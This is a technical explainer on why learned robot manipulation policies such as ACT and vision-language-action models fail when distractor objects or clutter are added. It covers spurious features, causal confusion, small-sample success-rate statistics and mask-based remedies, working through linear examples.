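# How distractor objects and clutter break learned robot manipulation policies

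## Learned manipulation policies, distractors and how robustness is measured

A visuomotor policy is a neural network that takes in camera images, and usually the robot's joint positions, and outputs movements for a robot arm. Engineers train such policies to pick up objects, put them in containers, open drawers or fold laundry. A good policy rarely fails in a tidy scene that resembles its training scenes, but it often fails when a few objects irrelevant to the task are added to the table.

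In *What Matters, When?*, Chavan, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a policy in simulation to pick up an object and place it in a container, with both in random positions. On an otherwise empty table, the policy completed 99.7% of its attempts. When the team added three objects of the same colour as the target, the policy often reached for the wrong one and grasped the right object in only 39.2% of attempts. When it did grasp the right object, it lifted it 93.8% of the time, and once it had lifted the object, it placed it in the container 95.5% of the time.

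### How a policy learns from demonstrations

Imitation learning starts with someone performing the task through the robot, typically by steering the arm remotely. (In simulation a script can do it.) A computer records the camera images, the joint positions and the action many times a second. An action is a command to the arm, for example the joint positions it should reach next. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) treats the rest as a regression problem, under the name behaviour cloning: find network weights that make the predicted actions match the recorded ones. In its plainest form, training minimises the mean squared error

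L(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ ‖π_θ(oᵢ) − aᵢ‖²

Here oᵢ is the i-th recorded observation (images and joint positions), aᵢ is the action the demonstrator took at that moment, π_θ is the network with weights θ, and N is the number of recorded moments. No term in the sum specifies that the cup is relevant to the task and the stapler is not, so training can produce any mapping from observations to actions that lowers the error.

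Much of the evidence on distractors concerns one such policy, Action Chunking with Transformers (ACT), which Zhao, Kumar and colleagues introduced in *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (2023). Their robot has two arms and four cameras. An image network reduces each picture to a grid of 15 by 20 cells, and a transformer (a network in which every item of a sequence can use information from every other) combines the 1,200 cells with the joint positions. The transformer receives cells that show the target in the same way as cells that show a distractor, such as a stray mug.

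ACT then predicts a chunk of upcoming actions instead of only the next one. Each slightly wrong movement takes the arm somewhere the demonstrations cover less well, so small errors accumulate. With chunks, the policy makes fewer separate decisions and has fewer chances to drift. In the designers' tests, average success rose from 1% with single-step predictions to 44% with chunks of 100 steps. The training loss uses absolute instead of squared differences, which the designers found gave more precise movements.

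ACT is a small model, with about 80 million parameters. Zhao and colleagues train it from scratch for each task, which takes about five hours on one graphics card. Fifty demonstrations, or 10 to 20 minutes of recorded movement, are usually enough.

A vision-language-action model (VLA) starts instead from a vision-language model, already trained on large amounts of images and text, and is fine-tuned to output robot actions, so that one network can carry out many written instructions. π0 (Black, Brown and colleagues, *π0*, 2024) is typical. It joins a vision-language model of 3 billion parameters to a 300-million-parameter "action expert", so it is about forty times the size of ACT. The team first trained it on more than 10,000 hours of robot data, including their own recordings, which covered 7 robot configurations and 68 tasks. They then fine-tuned it on smaller, carefully chosen datasets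 for particular jobs. π0 still learns by imitation. The network learns to turn random noise into the demonstrated chunk of 50 actions over ten small steps, and the training loss is again a squared error. Its successor, π0.5, appears often in the newer experiments, and *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) notes that robotics teams still widely use it as a base for fine-tuning.

### What an extra object can do

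A distractor is an object in the scene that plays no part in the task, such as an orange next to the apple the robot has to fetch. Clutter is the combined effect of the number, appearance and arrangement of distractors. If the demonstrations contained no distractors, adding some creates a distribution shift, which is a difference between the conditions in training and in use.

Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, changed the background, lighting, table texture, camera position and distractors one at a time for two versions of RT-1, an earlier transformer policy. Moving the camera or changing the table's texture hurt both versions considerably. Distractors made relatively little difference, both in simulation and on the real robot. The novelty of an extra object is therefore not enough to explain a collapse like the one in the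 opening example.

One possible cause is a spurious feature, which predicts the demonstrated action in the training data but does not determine the right action. Suppose every demonstration shows one red block on a bare table. Color then predicts where the gripper goes as well as shape does, and a policy that relies only on color makes no mistakes until someone adds a red cup. The likely result is target confusion, in which the robot moves competently but toward the wrong object. In *Distracted Robot*, Rasouli, Alban and colleagues (2025) tested five VLAs in cluttered scenes and saw many cases of target confusion. Robots grasped a screwdriver instead of a spoon, and a can of Spam instead of a can of 7UP. On the physical arm, a single distractor was sometimes enough to cause this kind of error.

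An extra object can also cause problems without being mistaken for the target, by hiding the target from the camera or getting in the robot's way. The success rate of one model, SpatialVLA, fell to zero at the heaviest level of occlusion tested by Rasouli and colleagues, who had excluded scenes with more than half of the target out of view. In the same simulated tests, π0 touched at least one distractor in 84% of cases. It completed the task in 47% of cases, but in only 9.3% without touching a distractor.

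Of these harms, only target confusion is certain evidence that the policy relies on an irrelevant feature. A person looking through the same camera might also lose track of a half-hidden spoon. A policy that has identified the spoon correctly may still knock over a box on the way, because its demonstrations contained no obstacles to steer around. Improving how the policy identifies its target would not prevent that collision.

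A drop in the overall success rate doesn't show which of these failures occurred. Neither does the category "fail to reach target" in the failure analysis by Rasouli and colleagues, which includes both collisions and wrong grasps. Studies can provide more detail by recording which object the gripper reached for, or by scoring picking, lifting and placing separately, as Chavan and colleagues did.

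### Rollouts, success rates and simulators

A rollout is one complete attempt at a task by a policy, and the success rate is the share of rollouts that complete the task. Squared error on held-back demonstrations is faster to measure than rollouts, but it predicts success poorly. Li and colleagues tested how well different substitute measures tracked the success of six trained policies on the real robot. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the correlation averaged 0.31 for error on held-back data and 0.92 for rollouts in their simulator.

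That simulator is SIMPLER, which simulates two common real robot set-ups so that researchers can test policies trained on real-world data. The other test bed that recurs in this literature is LIBERO (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), which has 130 simulated tasks with written instructions and 50 human demonstrations of each, so researchers can both train and test a policy in simulation.

Simulation lets an experimenter run the same scene hundreds of times, with and without one particular object, whereas with a physical arm somebody has to put everything back by hand. But simulated and real success rates can diverge badly. Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, a survey of robot hands and how researchers test them, cites a policy that succeeded in 6 of 50 simulated attempts at a task and 47 of 50 real ones. SIMPLER is designed to rank policies in the right order without necessarily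 matching their absolute success rates.

Researchers usually measure robustness as the success rate in the altered scene minus the success rate in the original one, in percentage points. Both rates depend on how the experimenter set up the test. Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* with LIBERO's ten object-picking tasks. In six of them, the target is in exactly the same place in all 50 standard starting scenes, and these scenes are very close to the ones the demonstrations start from. Two VLAs, X-VLA and π0.5, each succeed about 98% of the time in these scenes. Ide and colleagues then moved the target by 4 to 12 centimetres and, to exclude impossible placements, kept only those where a third model succeeded at least three times in four. X-VLA's success rate fell to 22.1% and π0.5's to 89.5%.

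That experiment added no new objects, but it is relevant to distractors because it shows that a policy can score almost perfectly in the original scene while coping only with positions it has seen. Such a policy may fail in an altered scene for reasons that have little to do with clutter. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) similarly reports that models scoring above 90% on the standard tasks nearly collapse when object positions change.

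Seemingly minor settings also affect success rates. By default, π0.5 carries out 50 actions before it uses a new camera image, and it succeeds on 40.2% of the moved placements. With ten actions between images, the same network reaches the 89.5% above. Ide and colleagues also found that LIBERO-Plus, a robustness benchmark of 10,030 altered LIBERO tasks, appends strings of technical parameters to most of its written instructions. Removing these strings raised the success rates of two small VLAs by up to 51.7 percentage points and changed those of eight other models by at most 8.2 points. The added text therefore caused much of the two small models' apparent sensitivity to the scene.

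### What twenty attempts can prove

Physical trials are expensive, so the samples are small. Chavan and colleagues repeated their experiment on a real arm with 20 rollouts per condition. In one of their two tasks, standard ACT succeeded 17 times in the clean scene and never with distractors present. A version they modified to resist distractors succeeded 13 times with the same kinds of distractors. The corresponding success rates of 85%, 0% and 65% are imprecise because each is based on only 20 rollouts.

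A confidence interval gives the range of underlying success rates that are reasonably compatible with such a count. For k successes in n attempts, with p = k/n and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the Wilson interval runs between the two values of

[p + z²/(2n) ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

Wilson's interval is roughly 43 to 82% for 13 successes in 20, 64 to 95% for 17 in 20, and 0 to 16% for 0 in 20. The simpler textbook formula, p ± z √(p(1 − p)/n), gives an interval of exactly zero for 0 in 20, which wrongly implies that twenty failures prove success is impossible. Abuelsamen recommends Wilson's version partly because it avoids this problem.

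The collapse is therefore real, since one interval ends at 16% and the other starts at 64%. The improvement from 0 to 13 successes is real too. These data cannot establish whether the modified policy among distractors is still worse than standard ACT in a clean scene. Their success rates differ by 20 percentage points, and Abuelsamen warns that a standard test cannot detect a difference of that size with twenty trials per method.

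Estimating a single success rate to within about ten percentage points either way takes around 100 rollouts. Comparing two policies takes somewhat fewer rollouts per policy if both start from the same scenes. Abuelsamen calculates that 57 matched pairs are enough to detect a twenty-point difference, assuming the two policies disagree on 30% of the scenes. Few experiments run that many. Among the studies of robot hands in the survey that state a count of real trials per condition, the median is 15 and the most common number is 10. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (TRI LBM Team, 2025), from a group at the Toyota Research Institute, used 50 real and 200 simulated rollouts for each combination of task, policy and condition, with blind trials on the real robots. Even 50 rollouts leave a margin of about 13 points either way when the true rate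 is near one half.

Simulated results have much narrower confidence intervals, but these can leave out variation between training runs. The 39.2% in the opening example comes from 600 rollouts, and its Wilson interval is only about 35 to 43%. The formula treats every rollout as independent, although these came from three training runs of the same design, so a fourth run could well land outside the interval. The TRI team also states that its own figures don't account for variation in training.

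## Theory: why a policy trained on images can come to depend on irrelevant objects

If two rules produce the same actions in every demonstration, they have the same training error, so the demonstrations don't determine which one the network learns. A simple example with one gripper and two objects shows this using only school algebra.

### A distractor that moves with the target

Suppose a gripper slides along a ruler on the table. The target, a cup, stands at x centimetres, and the right action is to go to x. In every demonstration a bowl stands c centimetres to the right of the cup, at d = x + c. A linear policy computes

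a = w₁x + w₂d + b

with two weights and a constant. Substituting x + c for d gives

a = (w₁ + w₂)x + w₂c + b

which equals x in every demonstration as long as w₁ + w₂ = 1 and b = −w₂c. The weights (1, 0) follow the cup. The weights (0, 1) follow the bowl and subtract the offset. Even (3, −2) fits. All of them have zero error on the demonstrations, including held-back ones, because the bowl is in its usual place there too.

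If we measure the cup and bowl positions from their averages, the constants disappear and the two inputs become the same number. Gradient descent from zero then changes both weights by the same amount at every step, until each is 1/2. This is the exact fit with the smallest norm, meaning the smallest w₁² + w₂². *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) uses the same fact for larger models, that gradient descent from zero finds the smallest-norm fit when many exact fits exist. If someone then slides the bowl 10 cm without moving the cup, half of that shift enters the action, so the gripper closes 5 cm away from the cup.

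The split is equal only when both objects affect the network's features equally strongly. Suppose the bowl is large and bright, and moving it one centimetre changes its feature three times as much as moving the cup one centimetre changes the cup's. The smallest-norm fit then gives the bowl 90% of the influence (k²/(1 + k²) for a feature k times as strong), and the gripper misses by 9 cm. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion by analysing the start of training. When the weights are zero, the gradient for each factor is proportional to its covariance with the action, so the factor that varies on a larger scale gets the larger first step.

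Cameras also locate some objects better than others. Let the network's estimate of the cup's position have a standard deviation of 2 cm, because the cup is small and the gripper often hides it, and let the estimate for the bowl have a standard deviation of 1 cm. If the cup's position varies widely between demonstrations, the best weights still add up to almost exactly 1. What remains is the error of the two estimates. If these errors are independent, its variance is

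4w₁² + w₂²

With w₁ + w₂ = 1, this is smallest at w₁ = 0.2 and w₂ = 0.8. Moving the bowl 10 cm then shifts the gripper 8 cm off target. In undisturbed scenes, however, the typical error is 0.9 cm, compared with 2 cm for a policy that uses the cup alone. An engineer who compares the two policies on held-out demonstrations will therefore choose the one that depends on the bowl. Recording more demonstrations of the same kind only makes the estimate of w₂ more precise.

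### Learned weights and true weights

The cup and bowl come from Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues (2025), in *CIVIL*, who work out the general linear case. Stack the inputs from all recorded moments as the rows of a matrix Z, and let W* be the weights that describe how the human actually chooses actions. Training can then end at any

Ŵ = W* + V, where ZV = 0

The matrix V lies in the null space of the training inputs, so multiplying any of them by V gives zero. In the bowl example, W* is (1, 0) and V is t(−1, 1) for any number t, so the learned weights are (1 − t, t). Moving the bowl by δ causes an error of tδ, which is 5 cm for t = 1/2 and δ = 10 cm. V does no harm while the bowl keeps its usual place, but once the correlation changes, the test inputs multiplied by V no longer give zero, and the robot's actions differ from the human's. More demonstrations with the same correlation add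 rows to Z but leave V in its null space.

Only an exact linear relationship between inputs produces this null space. Dai and colleagues attribute it to any non-zero correlation, which is too strong. If the bowl's offset varies by even a few millimetres, independently of the cup, and the network receives both positions exactly, (1, 0) is the only perfect fit. But images have large null spaces even when no objects are correlated. A colour image of 640 by 480 pixels contains 921,600 numbers, while ten minutes of recording at 50 frames per second yields 30,000 images. A linear map from pixels to actions would therefore have far more weights than the data could determine.

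An imperfect correlation can still leave its mark through regularisation, a penalty on large weights that engineers often add to the training loss. Let the bowl's offset vary with variance s², and let the penalty be λ(w₁² + w₂²). With a widely varying cup position and exact observations, the bowl's weight comes out at about

λ / (s² + 2λ)

Without a penalty it is zero. When λ equals s² it is one third, and as the offset becomes fixed it approaches one half.

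Bombari and Mondelli prove a high-dimensional version of this. Each input combines a core feature, which determines the answer, with a spurious feature correlated with the core feature. They measure reliance on the spurious feature by replacing the core feature with an unrelated one and checking whether the model's output still correlates with the original answer. When the data determine the weights uniquely, regression without a penalty shows no reliance on average, but adding a penalty introduces it. With Gaussian data and enough samples, the penalty that minimizes ordinary test error lies in a range where reliance is positive and increases with the penalty.

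Removing the penalty doesn't solve the problem for large networks. Bombari and Mondelli also analyse a model with far more parameters than training samples, in which a fixed random layer feeds a trained linear layer. When trained without a penalty, this model behaves like linear regression with a positive penalty, so it still relies somewhat on the spurious feature. They confirm the pattern in small image-classification experiments. These results don't involve robots, but they explain how a policy can rely on a correlation that its training data partly contradict.

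### Objects that never changed, and cues that were once unique

A different problem arises with an object that never moves in training, such as a toolbox that stands in the same corner in every demonstration. The toolbox's position, measured from its average, is always zero, so the gradient for its weight is also zero and training leaves the weight at its initial value. If that value is 0.3, moving the toolbox 10 cm shifts the gripper 3 cm, while a value of 0 means that moving the toolbox has no effect. The demonstrations contain no evidence about whether the toolbox matters, whereas in the bowl example they fit the bowl and the cup equally well.

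Similarly, if a patch of table was bare in every demonstration, the data don't directly show how the policy should respond to a mug there. Image networks reuse the same weights across the picture, so the response depends on what those weights learned from other patches or from earlier training on other images. The mug's effect could be negligible or severe. This helps explain why Li and colleagues found that distractors made little difference to RT-1, while three extra objects caused most grasps to fail in the experiment by Chavan and colleagues.

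Those three objects had the same colour as the target, like the red cup in the earlier example of the red block. Colour was enough to find the target until another object of that colour appeared. The error then depends on how the network uses colour. If it sends the gripper to the average position of all red pixels, and the cup is 20 cm from the block and covers as many pixels, the gripper moves to the midpoint, 10 cm from the block. If it sends the gripper to the strongest red response, the gripper reaches for either the block or the cup, and sometimes that is the cup.

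The training scenes here had no distractors, so no distractor could be correlated with anything. Randomising the block's position doesn't help, because the colour moves with the block. Chavan and colleagues randomised it, and the look-alikes still misled their policy. The training data can distinguish "go to the block" from "go to whatever is red" only if they include scenes with red objects that the demonstrator leaves alone.

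### Correlations in pooled datasets

Large policies learn from data that many laboratories recorded separately. The pooled data can contain correlations even if every laboratory randomised its own scenes. Xing and colleagues developed a theory of how this happens, and they call a model's reliance on spurious features shortcut learning.

They divide the factors behind an observation into task-relevant ones, u, such as the object's position and the instruction, and task-irrelevant ones, v, such as the viewpoint and the background. The right action depends only on u. A policy has learned a shortcut if its action also depends on v. The opportunity arises when u and v are not independent in the training data, that is, when p(u, v) ≠ p(u)p(v). Xing and colleagues measure the dependence with the normalised mutual information

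Ī(u, v) = 2 I(u, v) / (H(u) + H(v))

The entropy H measures variety in bits. For n equally likely values it is log₂ n, so four values give 2 bits. The mutual information I(u, v) is the number of bits that knowing v reveals about u. The index is 0 if the factors are independent and 1 if each determines the other.

Now pool two sub-datasets of equal weight, with u and v independent inside each. Suppose they have no values in common, so that one laboratory's target positions and viewpoints never occur in the other's data. Knowing the viewpoint then reveals which laboratory recorded the scene and nothing else about the target, which makes the mutual information exactly 1 bit. The entropy of each pooled factor is the average of its two separate entropies, plus 1 bit for the choice of laboratory. Inserting these values gives

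Ī = 4 / (C + 4)

where C = H(u₁) + H(u₂) + H(v₁) + H(v₂) is the total diversity within the two sub-datasets.

If each laboratory used one position and one viewpoint, C is 0 and the index is 1. If all four entropies are 2 bits, C is 8 and the index is 4/12, or 1/3. Counting directly gives the same value, since the pool has eight positions and eight viewpoints, with 3 bits of entropy each, and 2 × 1/(3 + 3) is 1/3.

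However, the mutual information is 1 bit in both cases, and diversity within the sub-datasets lowers the index only by raising the denominator. Even with eight positions, the viewpoint still identifies which four are possible. The formula therefore doesn't prove that a policy trained on the more diverse pool will ignore the viewpoint. Xing and colleagues hypothesize that their index is linked to what policies learn, and they test this in simulation and on a real arm.

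The assumption of independence within each sub-dataset also matters a great deal, and the bowl example violates it. With eight equally likely cup positions, the cup and the bowl each have 3 bits of entropy and share all 3, so the index is 1. It would still be 1 with a thousand positions.

Xing and colleagues examined Open X-Embodiment, a pool of more than a million recorded robot episodes. Only 165 of its 182,158 tasks appear in more than one sub-dataset, so the assumption of "nothing in common" is close to true for instructions. The independence assumption is less well supported, because in one sub-dataset the background changed as people moved around the laboratory, and the tasks changed over the same period.

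For sub-datasets that do share some values, Xing and colleagues give an upper bound:

Ī ≤ 1 − C / (C + 4 − K)

K is the sum of the probabilities that each sub-dataset assigns to shared values of u and of v. It ranges from 0, where the bound equals the earlier formula, to 4, where everything overlaps and the bound is zero. With C = 8 and K = 2, the bound is 0.2.

This bound is wrong as stated, because the proof drops the terms for shared values, which is valid only if each shared value is equally likely in both sub-datasets. Suppose one laboratory uses a white table 90% of the time and independently puts the target on the left 90% of the time, while the other does each 10% of the time, also independently. Both laboratories use both tables and both sides, so K is 4 and the bound gives zero. But in the pooled data, the target is on the left 82% of the time when the table is white, and the index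 is 0.32. Requiring equal frequencies repairs the bound. It also changes the practical advice, because it isn't enough for every combination to appear somewhere in the data.

An experiment with a real robot in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) shows how much uneven pairings of motions and backgrounds in the demonstrations can affect a policy. The robot had to pull a book from a shelf, horizontally if nothing lay on top of it and vertically if another book did. Both motions were equally common in the demonstrations, but each appeared more often with one background colour. The researchers tested the policy against the white background, which had mostly accompanied the horizontal motion, and made small changes to the number and position of the other books. The policy succeeded in 44% of attempts, and it often pulled horizontally and made the upper book fall. After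 the researchers identified the demonstrations behind these failures and rebalanced the data, the success rate rose to 84%.

### Why a compact representation is not enough

Forcing the network to compress each image into a few numbers can reduce the number of demonstrations it needs, but doesn't ensure that those numbers exclude clutter. Dai and colleagues argue that the number of demonstrations needed grows exponentially with the number of features the policy uses, but their formulas support a weaker claim. In their linear model, each feature adds roughly the same amount to the expected squared error, and that amount is inversely proportional to the number of samples. Doubling the number of features therefore requires about twice as many samples to keep the total error constant.

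In the bowl example, suppose the network can pass only one number to the rest of the policy, either the cup's position, x, or the bowl's, d. The two have the same entropy and predict the action equally well, since the rest of the policy can subtract c from d to get x. A criterion based only on the size of the representation and how well it predicts the demonstrated actions therefore gives both the same score. When the position estimates are noisy, the bowl scores higher, because its position predicts the action to within 1 cm, compared with 2 cm for the cup's.

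A bottleneck can remove an object that moves independently of the action, because encoding that object takes up capacity without helping to predict the action. It doesn't push the network to ignore a toolbox that stays in the same corner throughout training. The toolbox never varies, so it carries no information in the training data, and the network can stay sensitive to it without penalty. If the block is the only red object in training, a bottleneck also doesn't favor "the position of the block" over "the position of the red thing", because the two descriptions are equally short.

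The same limit applies to an object-centric representation, which encodes a scene as a small set of separate objects. At best, it would give the policy one entry for the cup and another for the bowl. This would make the bowl easier to ignore, but the policy would still have to learn which object to ignore, and the demonstrations still establish only that w₁ + w₂ = 1.

### Where the missing information can come from

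In the noise-free linear example, a single demonstration with the bowl out of place is enough to fix the bowl's weight, w₂, at zero. If the bowl stands δ cm from its usual position and the human still goes to the cup, a perfect fit requires w₂δ = 0, and δ is not zero.

When estimates are noisy, the amount of variation matters. If the bowl's offset varies between demonstrations with a standard deviation of 2 cm, the best weight for the bowl falls only from 0.8 to 0.44. With a standard deviation of 10 cm, it falls to 0.04, and moving the bowl 10 cm then causes an error of 4 mm. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) likewise concludes from research on large policies that more data reduces shortcut learning only when it introduces the relevant variation.

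Deliberately changing the scene in this way is an intervention. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) explains why better analysis of the existing recordings cannot replace interventions. A standard statistical test checks whether an input still helps to predict the action once the previous state and action are known. An object that stands still does not help, because the previous image already showed where it was. The test would therefore rule out the bowl as a cause of the action, but it would also rule out the cup, which stands still until the robot picks it up. De Haan and colleagues instead ask the expert what to do in selected situations, or run candidate policies and compare how well they perform.

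A person can also supply the information directly. In Dai and colleagues' method, the teacher attaches markers to the important objects or names them aloud, which in the linear example amounts to setting w₂ to zero by hand. A pretrained recognition model can help with the look-alike problem because it has learned from other images what distinguishes a cup from a bowl, but a person or a written instruction must still specify that the task concerns the cup.

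General remedies from computer vision have similar requirements. *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models* (2026) describes several of them. One minimises the error on the worst-affected group of images, which requires group labels. Another penalises predictors that work in some environments but not others, so it needs data from several environments. Masking the background requires a way to tell which pixels are background.

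The robot's own attempts are another source, because a policy that packs the wrong item gets a poor result. *Exploratory Midtraining for Robot Policies* (2026) tested a policy whose earlier training included exploratory data. In 3 of 20 trials, the policy packed an item that the instruction didn't name. After further training on the robot, it did so in 0 of 20. The confidence intervals overlap, so the improvement could be chance.

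*Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) reports that shaping a policy's internal predictions can reduce shortcuts without more diverse data. However, the method relies on a prediction target that stays the same across domains, and choosing that target requires an assumption about which differences are irrelevant. Plain imitation has no such assumption. The reported gains are for changes in camera, lighting, background and sensor noise, where the assumption is fairly safe. It is harder to specify in advance which objects are irrelevant, because the same bowl can be clutter in one task and the target in another.

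### Is it causal confusion or covariate shift?

De Haan and colleagues described the underlying fault as causal misidentification, now usually called causal confusion, in which the policy treats something correlated with the expert's action as a cause of that action. In their example, a light on a car's dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes, so a network whose input images include the dashboard can learn to brake when the light is on. It predicts the recorded actions very well but drives badly. They prove, under mild assumptions, that a model can predict the expert's response to every possible intervention on the inputs only if it has correctly identified which inputs are causes.

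*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) rejects the causal diagnosis. It attributes the problem to covariate shift, a change in the distribution of inputs while the right response to each input stays the same. Feedback drives this shift because the policy's mistakes change its later inputs. For example, after a driving policy brakes wrongly, its inputs show evidence of braking, so it brakes again. In the worst case, these errors grow with the square of the task's length.

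They mainly argue that de Haan and colleagues' experiments contain no true confounder, meaning no hidden common cause, because the learner observes every relevant variable. Behaviour cloning would therefore find the right policy if it had unlimited data covering all situations. They attribute the failures to limited data or unsuitable models. When they trained plain behaviour cloning on 25 expert recordings in each of seven standard control tasks, it performed about as well as the expert in nearly all of them. They accept that a hidden confounder would cause failures even with unlimited data.

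The feedback half of this account fits distractors poorly. If somebody moves a bowl before the attempt begins, the robot's earlier mistakes didn't cause the change, and the policy's first action can already be wrong. Feedback may make things worse afterwards, when the misdirected arm reaches positions that no demonstration covers. The broader term does fit, because the right response to each scene is the same as before and only the mix of scenes has changed.

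The guarantee for behaviour cloning requires data that cover all situations. A bowl fixed at x + c violates this condition, because even unlimited demonstrations would include none with the bowl elsewhere. Spencer and colleagues class a problem as easy if the policy class contains the expert's policy, since training can then drive the error to zero and recover the expert. The bowl example fits that definition because the policy class includes the expert's weights, (1, 0). Yet the learned policy has zero training error and still misses the cup by 5 cm.

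The diagnosis matters mainly because it affects which remedy to try. For problems of moderate difficulty, Spencer and colleagues propose giving more weight to the demonstrations that resemble what the policy encounters when it runs. This can't work if no demonstration resembles the new scene. Asking an expert for corrections while the robot runs doesn't help either if the bowl keeps its usual place during those runs, because the corrections then fit both rules, just as the original demonstrations did. Under either diagnosis, someone has to move the bowl during data collection or specify that it is irrelevant.

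### Shortcuts that more data cannot remove

Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, argue that some shortcuts are exact solutions of the imitation problem, which no amount of data removes. Their argument concerns a residual head, a small network that learns to correct the actions of a large, frozen policy from moments when a human operator takes over. If the large policy proposes a_b and the operator does a_h, the head's training label is

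Δ* = a_h − a_b

If the head also receives a_b as an input, it can produce the −a_b part of the label perfectly by negating that input. It still has to learn a_h, the operator's entire action. Guo and colleagues prove that training such a head is equivalent to training a new policy from scratch on the same inputs. Adding a_b to any solution for the head gives a solution for the new policy with the same loss.

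The small head thus has to learn the whole task from a handful of corrections, without using the large policy's skill. In a simulated task of placing a thermal pad, the large policy alone succeeded in 57.5% of attempts. Adding a head that received the large policy's action as input reduced the success rate to 40%, while adding a head without that input raised it to 95%. With unlimited and varied corrections, the head would learn the operator's behaviour and the combined policy would work well, so the proof doesn't show that the copying is harmful in itself.

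The argument applies only to inputs that are themselves a term in the training label. Guo and colleagues distinguish this from the usual case, in which an input merely happens to predict the label. A distractor is an example of the usual case, because the demonstrated action is x, which doesn't include the bowl's position. In the linear example, demonstrations that vary the bowl's position independently of the cup's does remove the bowl's weight, completely if the network sees both objects exactly and almost completely if it doesn't.

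## Experiments that keep distractors in the training scene and then change them

A direct way to test whether a policy depends on an irrelevant detail is to keep that detail in every demonstration and then change it at test time. De Haan and colleagues began this line of work with simple control tasks and video games, and later experiments applied the method to objects on a robot's table.

### Extra input that made imitation worse

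De Haan and colleagues trained pairs of policies on the same demonstrations. The tasks were MountainCar (rocking an underpowered car up a hill), a simulated hopping leg and three Atari games. One policy in each pair also received the expert's previous action, shown in the games as a small number on the screen, and the other did not.

The policies that received the previous action needed many more demonstrations to reach the same score, and some never reached it. In Pong, the policy that received the previous action predicted held-out expert actions better than the policy without it, but played worse. De Haan and colleagues point to a similar pattern in another team's driving simulator results. A policy that also received the car's past positions predicted the expert's actions better, but drove only about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions.

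Their remedy uses a mask, a list of ones and zeros that switches each feature of the observation on or off. With n features there are 2ⁿ possible masks, too many to train a separate policy for each, so they train a single network and draw a new random mask at every training step. The network receives the mask and the features left on, and learns to imitate the expert from them.

The next step is to find a good mask. In each round of the search, the policy attempts the task once with a new mask. A linear regression on all attempts so far then estimates a weight wᵢ for each feature, meaning how much the feature adds to the total reward. The next mask includes feature i with probability

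pᵢ = 1 / (1 + e^(−wᵢ/τ))

where τ sets how random the choice is. The final mask keeps the features with positive weights. If an expert is available, the search can instead score each mask by how well the policy's actions match the expert's answers in situations where differently masked policies disagree most.

This works best if each feature describes one thing, such as the position of the ball. So for the games, de Haan and colleagues used a β-VAE, a network trained to compress each frame into a few values (here 30 or 50) that vary independently. In Pong and UpNDown, the search raised the score to that of a policy that used the same compression but was never given the extra number. When the team changed the features that the Pong mask had switched off and turned the result back into images, the extra number changed but the ball and paddles stayed the same. Expert queries helped in the two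 tasks without images but not in the Atari games.

De Haan and colleagues acknowledge that they validated the method only in synthetic settings, which were simpler than the real problems they had in mind. Unlike a distractor, the extra number also changes with the policy's own actions. Guo and colleagues observe that causal confusion has since appeared in several forms, each needing its own fix, and that nobody has shown that a fix for one form works on another.

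### Removing six cubes from the table

*Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied the mask search to ACT in a task with distractors. In this simulated task, the right arm picks up a red cube and passes it to the left arm. The red cube starts at a random point in a 20 cm square. Six other cubes keep the same colours and positions in every demonstration and are absent from the test.

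The table gives the share of attempts that reached each stage, averaged over three training runs with 50 rollouts each. Causal-ACT is the version with the mask.

| Policy | Test scene | Touched cube | Lifted cube | Completed transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | Six distractors | 99% | 96% | 89% |
| ACT | No distractors | 87% | 54% | 23% |
| Causal-ACT | Six distractors | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| Causal-ACT | No distractors | 88% | 84% | 82% |

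Chen and colleagues give the last figure as 88% in the text but 82% in both of their tables. The 88% is probably a slip, since it is the rate for touching the cube.

Removing six irrelevant objects thus lowered ACT's success rate by 66 percentage points, although it made the scene simpler. Most of the drop came from failures after the arm had reached the cube. Without the distractors, ACT lifted the cube in 62% of the attempts in which the arm touched it, compared with 97% when they were present. After lifting the cube, ACT completed the transfer 43% of the time without the distractors, compared with 93% with them.

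The test scene contains no wrong object to reach for, so this is not target confusion. A small movement error would fit the numbers better, since a gripper that arrives two centimetres off may still bump into the cube but fail to grasp it. Chen and colleagues don't report how far the gripper missed, so this explanation is a guess.

Causal-ACT touched the cube about as often as ACT did. Its whole advantage came from lifting the cube and passing it on, which it did almost as reliably as in the training scene.

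### How Causal-ACT chooses its features

ACT's image network computes 512 features for each of its 15 by 20 image cells, or 153,600 in total. During training, Causal-ACT randomly switches each feature on or off with equal probability and gives the policy the mask, which shows which features are on. A search for the best mask then runs for 50 rounds. An attempt earns 1 point for touching the cube, 2 for lifting it, 3 for attempting the transfer and 4 for completing it. After the search, the policy always uses the best mask.

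Chen and colleagues left out the β-VAE because separating a robot's camera images into independent factors is difficult. They justify this with a proof that the function from the true causes to the action is unique even if the features influence one another. The proof assumes only that the action is not a direct cause of itself. It doesn't show that a search will find the true causes, or that any mask can separate them from everything else in the image. For example, if one feature responds to both the red cube and the blue cube next to it, a mask has to keep both or drop both.

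De Haan and colleagues tested this difficulty by rotating the MountainCar observations so that each feature became a mixture of the original ones. The score fell from −137 to −145 when the search used trials, and from −140 to −165 when it used expert queries. Mixed features therefore make the search less effective but not useless.

The number of features is a bigger concern, because a regression with 153,600 unknown weights and 50 data points has infinitely many exact solutions. The search may still find a mask that works better than most, since slight tendencies toward the right values can add up across many weights. But it can't identify which individual features belong to the red cube.

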